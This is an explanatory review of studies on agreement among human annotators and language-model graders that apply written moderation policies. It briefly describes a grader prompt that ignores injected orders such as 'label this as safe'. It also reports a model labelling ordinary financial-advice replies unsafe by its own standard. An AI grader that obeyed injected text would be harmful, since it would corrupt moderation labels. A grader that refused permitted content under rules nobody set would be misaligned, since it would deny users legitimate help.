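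Part of the gap is due to users disagreeing with each other. On the 134 comments that moderators had also reviewed, two users disagreed 28% of the time, so even a moderator who always sided with the majority of users would disagree with a randomly chosen user on at least 17% of comments. Users disagreed with the original decisions 30% of the time, only slightly more often than the moderators in the survey did.

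The study probably overstates how often users and moderators disagree across the whole forum. Reported comments are almost always contentious, because the writer thought the comment was acceptable and somebody else did not. Fewer than 10% of those invited completed the survey, and r/ChangeMyView was the only one of 20 communities whose moderators agreed to every part of the research.

Magdy and colleagues found a larger disagreement in their study of deleted Arabic posts. They mixed in 50 test posts that clearly did or didn't break a rule, to check that the annotators were paying attention and could use the standards. Annotators labelled 94% of these correctly on average. On the real posts, Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 under Facebook's standards, which implies that two annotators agreed about 77% of the time. But Facebook had removed all of these posts, and annotators found a violation in only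 41% of their judgments. As in the example about mourning, people could apply a policy competently and agree fairly well with each other, yet often disagree with the company that wrote it.

Annotators and Facebook disagreed mostly about support for Palestinian militant groups. They usually agreed about hate speech, including hatred of Jews. One post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook prohibits praise or support for people involved in terrorism, and may have read the prayer as support. None of the ten annotators personally thought the post should be removed. Magdy and colleagues can't tell whether Facebook misapplied its standards to such posts or the annotators misunderstood them.

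The posts came from people who answered a survey about Facebook's deletions, and 93% of them thought Facebook was highly biased, so the 41% is not an estimate for all Arabic posts that Facebook removes. Selection probably also explains why only 16 of the 448 posts came from users who had appealed successfully, since people who win an appeal have less reason to answer the survey.

Written standards also made less difference to agreement here than one would infer from the drop in kappa. When the same annotators gave their personal opinions, kappa fell to 0.37, which implies about 74% raw agreement, only three points lower than with the standards. Kappa fell further because annotators chose removal less often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. They had also just read the standards, which may have influenced their opinions.

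Outside labels can be unreliable too. Annotators for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, but kappa for scams was only 0.25. The paper compared how often hateful tweets and scams were removed in three ways, counting a tweet as a scam if one, two or all three annotators had flagged it. A platform's critics could do the same to check that their conclusions don't depend on one annotator's reading.

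### What senior reviewers agree on

Wu and colleagues had a language model search the web and draft about 340 rules for advertisements. Three senior content reviewers then scored each rule from 0 to 2 on whether it was clear enough to apply, whether it belonged to its subject area, and whether it suited the company's own policy. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for their scores.

| Subject of the rules | Clear | Belongs to the subject | Suits the company |
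|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative images | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Financial claims | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Misleading claims | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Offensive content | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Wu and colleagues write that agreement was generally highest on clarity and lowest on whether a rule suited the company. They reason that clarity is mostly a question of language, while suitability depends on the business and how much risk it accepts. This is plausible, but their figures only partly support it. For rules on exploitative images and financial claims, reviewers agreed more on clarity than on suitability, but the reverse was true for the other two subjects. In all four, they agreed least on whether a rule belonged to its subject.

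The financial rules stand out more than any difference between the questions. Reviewers scored them fairly high on average, but their agreement about which rules deserved those scores was close to chance or below it. Rules on financial claims depend heavily on a company's own compliance standards and the exact wording of disclaimers, which are hard to find on the web. Three people who enforce the same company's policy might still disagree about what a new rule should require.

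Reviewers scored the rules for clarity without applying them to any advertisements, so even high agreement on those scores wouldn't show that they would apply a rule the same way. For example, the sample policy prohibits both a gun pointing at the viewer and images that are "culturally or religiously insensitive". Reviewers could call both rules clear and still disagree much more often about which images break the second.

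## Language models as graders under a written policy

A human moderator has to remember most of a long policy while reading a post. A company can send a language model the full policy with every conversation, so the policy can run to hundreds of lines.

### What the grader receives

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes one way to use a language model as a grader under a written policy. Each request to the model has three parts. The first gives the model the role of content moderator, names the category to judge and sets the form of the answer. It also instructs the model to ignore any orders inside the conversation, because a user might have written "label this as safe". The second part contains the whole policy for that category. The third contains the conversation, with instructions to find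 the relevant criteria, apply each one and check the result against the policy's examples. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning, two yes-or-no labels and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

A grader asked only whether a text is harmful has to supply its own standard. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six models whether replies to requests such as financial advice were safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labeling most of them unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. A policy with a clause on financial advice would have settled for all six models whether such advice was acceptable.

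General-purpose models can act as graders, but developers also train models for the job. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two free-to-download models that label content by reasoning from a policy the user supplies. They are based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding consistent judgments on policy-labelling tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. A company can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary safety classifier needs retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these graders for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where label quality matters more than speed.

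### Cisco's specifications

Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco's AI security business, which labels conversations for its customers. They wrote a separate policy, which they call a constitution, for each category of harm. These policies are far more detailed than the short list of principles in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long.

The policy defines harassment by three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The grader checks them in order and must not flag the conversation if any is missing. Each element has exclusions. For example, an AI system does not count as a real target, and criticism does not count as hostile intent. The policy also separates harassment from neighbouring categories such as hate speech, gives worked examples with reasons, and records a ruling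 on every disputed case the team has investigated. When in doubt, the grader should flag only if all three elements are "unambiguously present".

The two labels cover intent (whether somebody tried to cause or obtain harm) and content (whether harmful material appeared). If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the assistant refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread without knowing it is full of abuse, the conversation may have harmful content without harmful intent.

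To write the specifications, Cisco merged its public definitions, its labelling team's workbook and its existing prompts, which sometimes contradicted each other. Several models then labelled conversations under the draft. When the models disagreed, an AI agent traced the disagreement to a passage and proposed an edit, which a person accepted, changed or rejected. Cisco therefore designed the specifications to reduce disagreement between models. The researchers tested them on conversations they hadn't used in these revisions.

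### Three people and three models

The first test used 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Four annotators labelled all of them with the full specifications. The researchers compared three of the annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) by counting how often each trio was not unanimous on intent.

| Split decisions per 1,000 conversations | Three people | Three models |
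|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For harassment, the difference is only about two conversations out of 392, so it is not evidence that models are more consistent. For non-violent crime, people disagreed on about 118 conversations and models on about 33.

Much of that gap probably comes from one clause, which lists piracy among the crimes the specification covers. Berlin and Swanda report about 100 piracy requests, such as how to download a copyrighted film for free, that only one of the four annotators flagged. These requests account for most of the 118 splits, unless the annotator who flagged them was usually the one left out of the comparison. A test with fewer piracy requests might have shown a much smaller advantage for the models.

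The researchers also examined 91 cases in which most of the people gave a different label from most of the models, and found that people had departed from the written policy in two ways. Some flagged a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, but not under another that also applied. The procedure may partly explain this, because the models judged each category in a separate request, while the annotators had a whole set of categories to apply. Others flagged content that looked harmful without checking for the elements the policy required. For example, two of the four annotators flagged a request for a bomb threat as harassment, although it named no target.

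### From a paragraph to a full specification

The second test used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Six models labelled a sample twice, once with a paragraph defining the category and once with the full specification. The six were the three above, two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 called Mini and Nano, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations each of the other models disagreed with Opus 4.6 about intent.

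| Model compared with Opus 4.6 | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

Disagreement fell in every case. The paper's headline claim of a 57-fold reduction comes from the largest proportional fall, from 22.9 to 0.4. That ratio is rough, since the margins of error are 9.0 on the first figure and 0.3 on the second. Some of the other falls are small enough to be uncertain, such as the one between Gemini and Opus on hateful content, from 2.5 to 1.7 with a margin of about 2 on each figure.

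Berlin and Swanda attribute the lower disagreement to the specification's exclusions. When models graded using the paragraph, they flagged fiction with no real target, insults aimed at an AI and security questions with legitimate uses. The specification addresses all of these cases. If this explanation is right, the models flagged fewer conversations under the specification, which by itself lowers raw disagreement.

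The paper doesn't give flag rates for each definition, but its sampling method shows roughly where the largest fall came from. For each category, the researchers took 200 conversations that Cisco's existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had classed as clean. They weighted the results to match real traffic, in which the base rate for harassment is 0.88%, so the 200 flagged conversations count for 8.8 in every 1,000. Each disagreement about a flagged conversation therefore adds 8.8 / 200, or 0.044, to the rate per 1,000, while each disagreement about one classed as clean adds 991.2 / 1,000, or 0.99.

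Under the paragraph, Mini and Opus disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000. Disagreeing on all 200 flagged conversations would account for only 8.8 of that, so they must have disagreed on at least 15 clean ones. Under the specification, the rate was 0.4 per 1,000. A single clean conversation would add more than that, so the two models must have agreed on every clean conversation and disagreed on about nine flagged ones.

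So most of the fall comes from conversations that one of the models had flagged but Cisco's system had classified as clean. Under the specification, presumably neither model flagged them. This is an improvement if Cisco doesn't want to label somebody who swears at a chatbot as a harasser, but it is mainly agreement about what isn't harassment. According to the paper, as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the specification. If each model had flagged 16 and they disagreed on nine, a conversation flagged by one would have had about a 72% chance of being flagged by the other. That is respectable, but much lower than an agreement rate of 99.96% suggests.

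A narrow specification can also miss cases that people consider harmful. An early version of the harassment document missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that annotators had labelled as harassment. Most of the misses were requests to make up defamatory claims about named politicians, and all four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26 missed conversations. Later revisions reduced the share missed to 48%. Berlin and Swanda describe the early document as too narrow, but treat the unflagged piracy requests as mistakes by the annotators. Either judgment may be right, but someone has to decide each time whether to revise the document or overrule the annotators.

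The experiment compares a long policy with a short definition, so it doesn't show what a policy adds to an overall impression. A short definition of hate speech did not improve agreement among people, and the same might be true of models, but the experiment didn't include a prompt without a definition. Cisco has a commercial interest in the method. It has not released the specifications, because they describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders can't repeat the test with the same documents.

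### The disagreements that remained

With the full specifications, the three largest models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories and both labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements by hand and found most of them ambiguous. The models typically cited different passages of the same document. More than 30 of the 191 involved role-play about real people, and more than 20 involved slurs in a possibly educational setting. The instruction to flag cautiously didn't resolve such cases, because the models treated users with different degrees of suspicion.

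When the smallest model, Nano, disagreed with Opus about whether a conversation had either harmful intent or harmful content, 93% of the time Nano had flagged the conversation and Opus had not. Nano tended to flag conversations based on keywords without applying the policy's exclusions. For example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussion of stereotypes as hate speech.

Berlin and Swanda also acknowledge that they tested only three categories, with models from three companies, and didn't test which parts of the specifications help. They can't tell whether the models did better than people because models apply rules more consistently or because models have the whole document in front of them for every decision. If the second explanation is right, better software for annotators might close some of the gap.

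### Graders with and without a policy

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond Binary Labels*. They had people label 236 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, then had three models label the same replies using three different prompts. The first was a general safety prompt. The second contained a policy for the relevant category (one of 84), with a definition, a list of violations and a list of permitted behaviour. The third contained a rubric written for the specific user request, with four or five yes-or-no questions and exceptions to each.

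For the story about the stolen coat, a grader using such a rubric might check whether the reply gives the tools and steps for removing a security tag, and exempt a story in which the tag simply comes off.

| What the grader received | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa between graders |
|---|---|---|
| General safety prompt | 81% to 87% | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| Policy for the category | 83% to 87% | 0.53 to 0.80 |
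| Rubric for the request | 89% to 95% | 0.83 to 0.86 |

The category policy made almost no difference. Two of the three graders matched people on one fewer reply than with the general prompt, and the third matched on five more. The graders didn't agree with each other much more often either. This shows that giving a grader a written policy isn't enough to raise agreement. It doesn't contradict Cisco's result, because Cisco's specifications are longer and its researchers had revised them repeatedly to remove disagreements.

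The rubrics raised agreement a good deal, probably because they already spell out what a violation would look like for each request, which leaves graders less to decide. Tencent's Hy3, a language model, wrote the rubrics and was also the grader that matched people best. If Hy3 misread the policy when writing a rubric, all three graders would have followed the same misreading. If the annotators used the rubrics too, part of the higher agreement comes from people and models following the same text.

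In another test, a written policy led a grader to flag more unsafe replies. *BabelSafe* includes a specially trained safety classifier that can work with or without the text of a rule. The classifier caught 38% of unsafe replies without the rule and 49% with it, and raised almost no false alarms either way. It caught 98% of unsafe user requests, which are easier to judge, even without the rule.

A policy matters most when a model couldn't guess its rules, such as a company's requirements for its own chatbot. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested small graders on such policies. Removing the whole policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, and the graders then called nearly everything safe. The researchers also deleted only the rule that a conversation had broken, which made "safe" the correct label. A small general-purpose model changed its label to safe 64% of the time, and 82% of the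 time when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. It may often have flagged conversations for reasons unrelated to the rule they broke. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the rules were reordered.

### Many rules at once

Cisco's graders judged one category at a time. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, where a grader reads a policy with many rules and lists every rule that a conversation breaks. The test has 1,000 conversations and three levels of difficulty. At the first level, policies have about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third rewrites the policy using invented concepts, so a grader can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

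GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. A single mistake about any rule counts as a failure, so these figures understate its accuracy on individual rules. If mistakes were independent, getting 96% of rules right would produce a perfect list of 16 about 52% of the time, and a perfect list of 29 about 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 therefore probably judged about 96% of individual rules correctly at the first two levels, and 94% at the third. That may be good enough for a yes-or-no verdict, but less so for telling a user which rule they broke.

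The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did poorly when given a whole policy, finding the exact set in only 2.0% of cases at the second level. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time, along with any related rules, and combined the answers, it found the exact set in 42.3%. GPT-5.5 also improved at that level, to 51.5%, but gained only about two points across all three levels. A company using a smaller grader may therefore need to split up its policy, which requires many more requests per conversation. OpenAI's results also suggest that applying several policies at once is difficult. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

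The reference answers in *SafePyramid* come from majority votes among three other language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with these answers more than 90% of the time, so some of the graders' apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers.

### People and models on the same rubric

A language model can apply a policy consistently and still interpret it differently from people. Two 2026 studies compared how closely people agreed with each other and with models on the same written questions.

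In the first *EUDAIMONIA* study, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. In a second study of 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine undesirable behaviours, Cohen's kappa was 0.73 between annotators. Between annotators and models, it was 0.65 for Opus, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Opus had an advantage because the researchers had revised the rubric until Opus's answers matched their reading of it. The same wording worked less well for models that weren't used in the revision.

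Agreement also varied by behaviour. Opus matched annotators 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented a personal life. On flattery, the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, but none of the three graders matched them more than 70%. With only 20 replies per behaviour, these figures are imprecise, but a gap of at least 20 points for every grader is unlikely to be due to chance. People seem to share a sense of when praise is excessive that isn't written in the rubric.

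Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots reply to users with symptoms of psychosis. With advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people applied the criteria to 64 replies with a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Three models, applying one criterion at a time, reached kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 when compared with the labels the two people agreed on.

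A majority vote of the three models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.74, no better than the best model alone. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. It was highest on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, which a grader can check by looking for a referral. Judging whether the reply encouraged or embellished the delusion takes more interpretation, and agreement was lowest there, though this may be the more dangerous failure. The overall kappa could therefore make the grader seem more reliable than it is on one of the most important criteria.

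The figures of 0.80 and 0.75 aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement between two individuals and the second measures agreement with labels that two people had discussed. The study is also small, with 16 different user messages. Neither rater had clinical training, so the kappa of 0.80 shows that two people could apply the criteria similarly but doesn't show whether a psychiatrist would have given the same answers.

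### Rewording the prompt and repeating the question

A grader's labels also depend on how the developer words the rest of the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Zhang varied whether the grader had to check each claim in a reply separately or give a single assessment, and whether the prompt described the grader as an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in wording.

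Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to label six chatbots' replies to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from wording, since the share differed by up to 20.1 points even among prompts of the same type. Average kappa between pairs of prompts was 0.62, so the model's labels under two different prompts agreed less, on average, than the labels of the two people in the psychosis study.

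Copyright requests accounted for most of the difference. The share of replies labelled harmful moved by 39.6 points for copyright, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could shift the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other six categories together could shift it by less than three. The shared definition is hard to apply to copyright because it isn't obvious what "actionable information" means when a chatbot has paraphrased a book. Cisco's annotators also departed from their specification mainly over piracy. A clause on how much copied text is too much might remove much of the variation, although Zhang didn't test this.

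For harassment, the label never changed, but only because the grader called none of the replies harmful under any prompt. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so the experiment can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

Even with an identical prompt, a model can give different labels on different runs. Berlin and Swanda saw this on borderline cases but labelled each conversation only once in their experiments. They argue that disagreement between models sets an upper limit on disagreement between runs, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to change their results. This is correct on average. Suppose one model flags a conversation with probability p and another with probability q, and each run is independent. The chance that they disagree is

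p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The bracket is the sum of each model's chance of disagreeing with itself on a second run, so half of it is the average for the two models. The last term is the extra disagreement caused by the models' different tendencies to flag. So if two models rarely disagree with each other, both are fairly stable on that set of conversations. But two stable models don't necessarily agree, because each can repeat its own label on every run and still differ from the other every time.

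## Why graders disagree about the same text

Graders that read the same long policy can still apply it differently. When three leading 2025 models checked replies against OpenAI's full Model Spec, pairs of models disagreed on average about more than a quarter of the replies.

### Three graders and the full Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, ran this test with Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders. Each grader received the Model Spec, a user's request and a reply from one of five OpenAI models, then labeled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers counted non-compliant and ambiguous labels as flags. Not all of these are harmlessness labels, because the Model Spec covers honesty, tone and needless refusals as well as harm.

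Of 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

Claude's strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of replies, and Claude's flag rate was 12.6 points higher. Claude must therefore have flagged (32.5 + 12.6) / 2, or about 22.5%, that o3 passed, while o3 flagged about 10% that Claude passed. The same calculation works for the other pairs:

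| Pair | Agreement | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of replies but still disagreed on 23% of them.

In one dispute, a parent asked a chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods. Claude flagged it, citing the Model Spec's emphasis on "factual accuracy and reliability". The Model Spec doesn't settle whether leaving out a well-established theory makes a reply inaccurate.

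In another case, a user asked the chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and it declined. Gemini passed the refusal under a passage that lets the assistant push back like a "conscientious employee" when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude flagged it under the exception for transforming text the user supplied. Both passages plausibly apply, and the graders prioritized different ones.

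Claude was the stricter grader in both cases, but it also passed an explanation of how banks assess loans, which o3 flagged for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversights.

The researchers built their scenarios to force trade-offs, so the kappa of 0.42 isn't an estimate for ordinary use. They had models write requests that set two values against each other, then rewrite them so that the user pushed for one side. One request is for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The 5,000 replies also seem to come from the harder scenarios. Their flag rates are too high for a random sample of scenarios, in which the majority verdict passed all five models' replies 76% of the time. Graders would probably agree more often on ordinary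 conversations, but kappa might not rise, because they would also flag fewer replies.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreements come from vague terms. Graders can more easily tell whether a chatbot did what the user asked than distinguish one level of harm from the next. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, judged 140 chatbot replies to requests about topics such as corruption and surveillance. They agreed 94.9% of the time on whether the chatbot had complied, with a kappa of 0.90. They gave the same harm score only 63% of the time, although their scores were nearly always within one point of each other.

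A policy can also omit the point that matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared people and models marking essays for the Thai bar exam. On one disputed type of answer, all six raters noticed the same missing citation, but the marking regulations didn't specify how many marks to deduct for it. One examiner was strict every time, two were lenient every time, and the three models always fell in between. The paper attributes the variation to the rubric, not the raters. The raters did choose different readings, but one more sentence in the regulations could have settled the size of the deduction.

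Clauses can conflict even when each is clear. Zhang and colleagues often found tension between the instruction to "assume best intentions" and the Model Spec's safety restrictions. If a user asks for information with both research and harmful uses, refusing may violate the instruction and answering may violate the restrictions.

Graders may also lack facts about the user. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that the assistant often doesn't know a user's intent or circumstances, and a grader reading the conversation later usually knows no more. For example, someone who asks how to remove security tags might own a shop. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 study in which more context reduced raters' own uncertainty, while discussion reduced disagreement between people with different perspectives. Other research they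 cite found that disagreements about what a sentence implies often persisted even with more context.

Finally, graders can start with different levels of suspicion. Suppose that thieves are five times as likely as other users to phrase a request in a certain way. A grader that starts with a 2% suspicion that the user is a thief should raise it to about 9% after reading the request. A grader that starts at 20% should raise it to about 56%. If the policy says to flag users who probably intend a crime, only the more suspicious grader flags this user, even though both interpret the policy and the evidence the same way. Different levels of suspicion also caused some of the disagreements that remained under Cisco's specifications.

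*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how strict graders are overall. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged replies from 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one rule at a time. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest. For the same chatbot and set of rules, the shares of replies that two graders called compliant could differ by more than nine percentage points. Gemini and GPT-4.1 also scored their own replies slightly higher under their own companies' rules.

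The gap between two graders' averages doesn't show how often they disagree on individual replies, as is the case with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also doesn't show whether the stricter grader is more likely to judge that users have bad intent or just applies a stricter standard for compliance.

Human annotators did no better on this task. Three of them judged 60 of the replies, and kappa for the three pairs was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low values to prevalence, because most of the replies were compliant.

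### Discretion when principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025) studied how much a set of principles leaves for raters to decide. They took 21 principles from an Anthropic project that had gathered public input and applied them to paired replies from two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's crowdworker data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which reply, if either, each principle favoured.

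The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a reply and none favours the other, so the rater has nothing to decide. They conflict if two of them favour different replies, and the rater must then choose which principle matters more. They are indifferent if none favours either reply, and then they don't help the rater choose.

The 21 principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs of replies. When the principles agreed on which reply was better, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh because Anthropic's crowdworkers judged by intuition and had never seen the principles.

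The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's reading of each principle. When the researchers asked models which reply was better overall, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time in both collections, compared with 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% and 7.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of what the study counts as arbitrary may therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o.

For pairs with a conflict, the researchers estimated a weight w for each principle, so that

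probability of siding with principle c over principle d = σ( w(c) − w(d) )

This is the formula a reward model uses to compare two replies, except that here it compares principles. Two raters who weight the principles differently can both take every principle seriously and still give different labels. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ranked the principles quite differently from human annotators.

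The same list of principles can also produce different labels depending on how a developer combines them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used principles that models had inferred from people's choices between replies. In one method, a model read the whole list and picked a reply. In the other, the model compared the replies under each principle separately, and a majority vote decided. The two methods picked the same reply 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles.

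Different models agreed 73% of the time on which reply a given principle favoured, and a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Using only one model would therefore remove less than a third of the disagreement.

### Measuring how ambiguous a rule is

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, treat disagreement as a measure of the rule itself. A panel of "reasonable interpreters" judges whether a reply complies with the rule. An interpretation counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has a legal or practical basis, and is free of contradictions. The ambiguity of the rule in a given case is the entropy of the panel's verdicts:

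D = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If all five members of a panel agree, D is 0 bits. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits. A three-to-two split gives −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no question.

The researchers adapted 56 rules from a constitution Anthropic published for Claude. Five freely available models then judged real replies from WildChat against each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models were split on more than half of the replies.

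The panel disagreed most about a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection from discrimination. It split on 94% of replies, and average entropy was 0.81 bits, higher than if every reply had produced a four-to-one split. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A grader must decide whether a cake recipe breaks the rule by not mentioning equality or complies because it denies nobody's rights. The panel included the two models that agreed so well in *Unpredictable Safety*, so the wording of the question seems to matter more here than the choice of models.

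Entropy doesn't distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who hold firm but opposite views. Dong and colleagues separate the two by asking each rater both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case. Answering only "permits" scores 1, only "prohibits" scores 0, and "both" or "neither" scores 0.5. If the average score is m, disagreement is 4m(1 − m), which runs from 0 to 1.

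Suppose a school bans students from using AI for homework, and a student uses it to quiz herself. If every rater says the policy neither permits nor prohibits this, disagreement is 1, entirely because individual raters can't decide. If half are sure it is allowed and half are sure it isn't, disagreement is also 1, but entirely because raters differ. The school needs to add a clause that covers private study in the first case, and to say which reading it meant in the second.

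### Telling graders how to interpret a rule

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and prescribe how to interpret it. He et al. adapted 12 strategies from principles that American judges use to interpret laws. One is to read the rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and another is to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. A third, called "omitted case", is to treat anything the rule doesn't address as outside its scope.

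The researchers tested the strategies on 5,000 WildChat conversations, using the five rules that had produced the most disagreement among the five models. The table gives average entropy in bits.

| What the reply must do | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
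| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. "Omitted case" was among the best for assumptions about the user, but it raised entropy from 0.64 to 0.67 for the rule on human control. The last column overstates the improvement because it uses the best strategy for each rule, chosen after the results were known. Even so, its 0.40 bits is equivalent to a panel splitting four to one on 55% of replies and agreeing on the rest.

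He et al. argue that, in theory, restricting the permitted interpretations cannot raise entropy, though they accept that results may differ in practice. The theoretical claim is true if only one interpretation remains and every grader follows it perfectly, but not in general. For example, a panel split four to one has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Removing three members of the majority leaves a one-to-one split, which raises the entropy to 1 bit.

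The models also had a bias when they were given no strategy. On average, all five tended towards broad interpretations, but for some rules most of them tended towards narrow ones.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the text. For this experiment, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each reply under all 12 strategies, and its 12 verdicts served as the panel. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules on which these verdicts disagreed most.

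The rules were rewritten using two methods. In the first, the smaller model wrote ten versions of a rule per round, and the version with the lowest entropy on a set of practice conversations advanced to the next round. In the second, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based 80% on agreement and 20% on closeness to the original wording. Seven people then judged whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning.

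The table shows average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations for the best rewrites that most of the seven accepted.

| Subject of the rule | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

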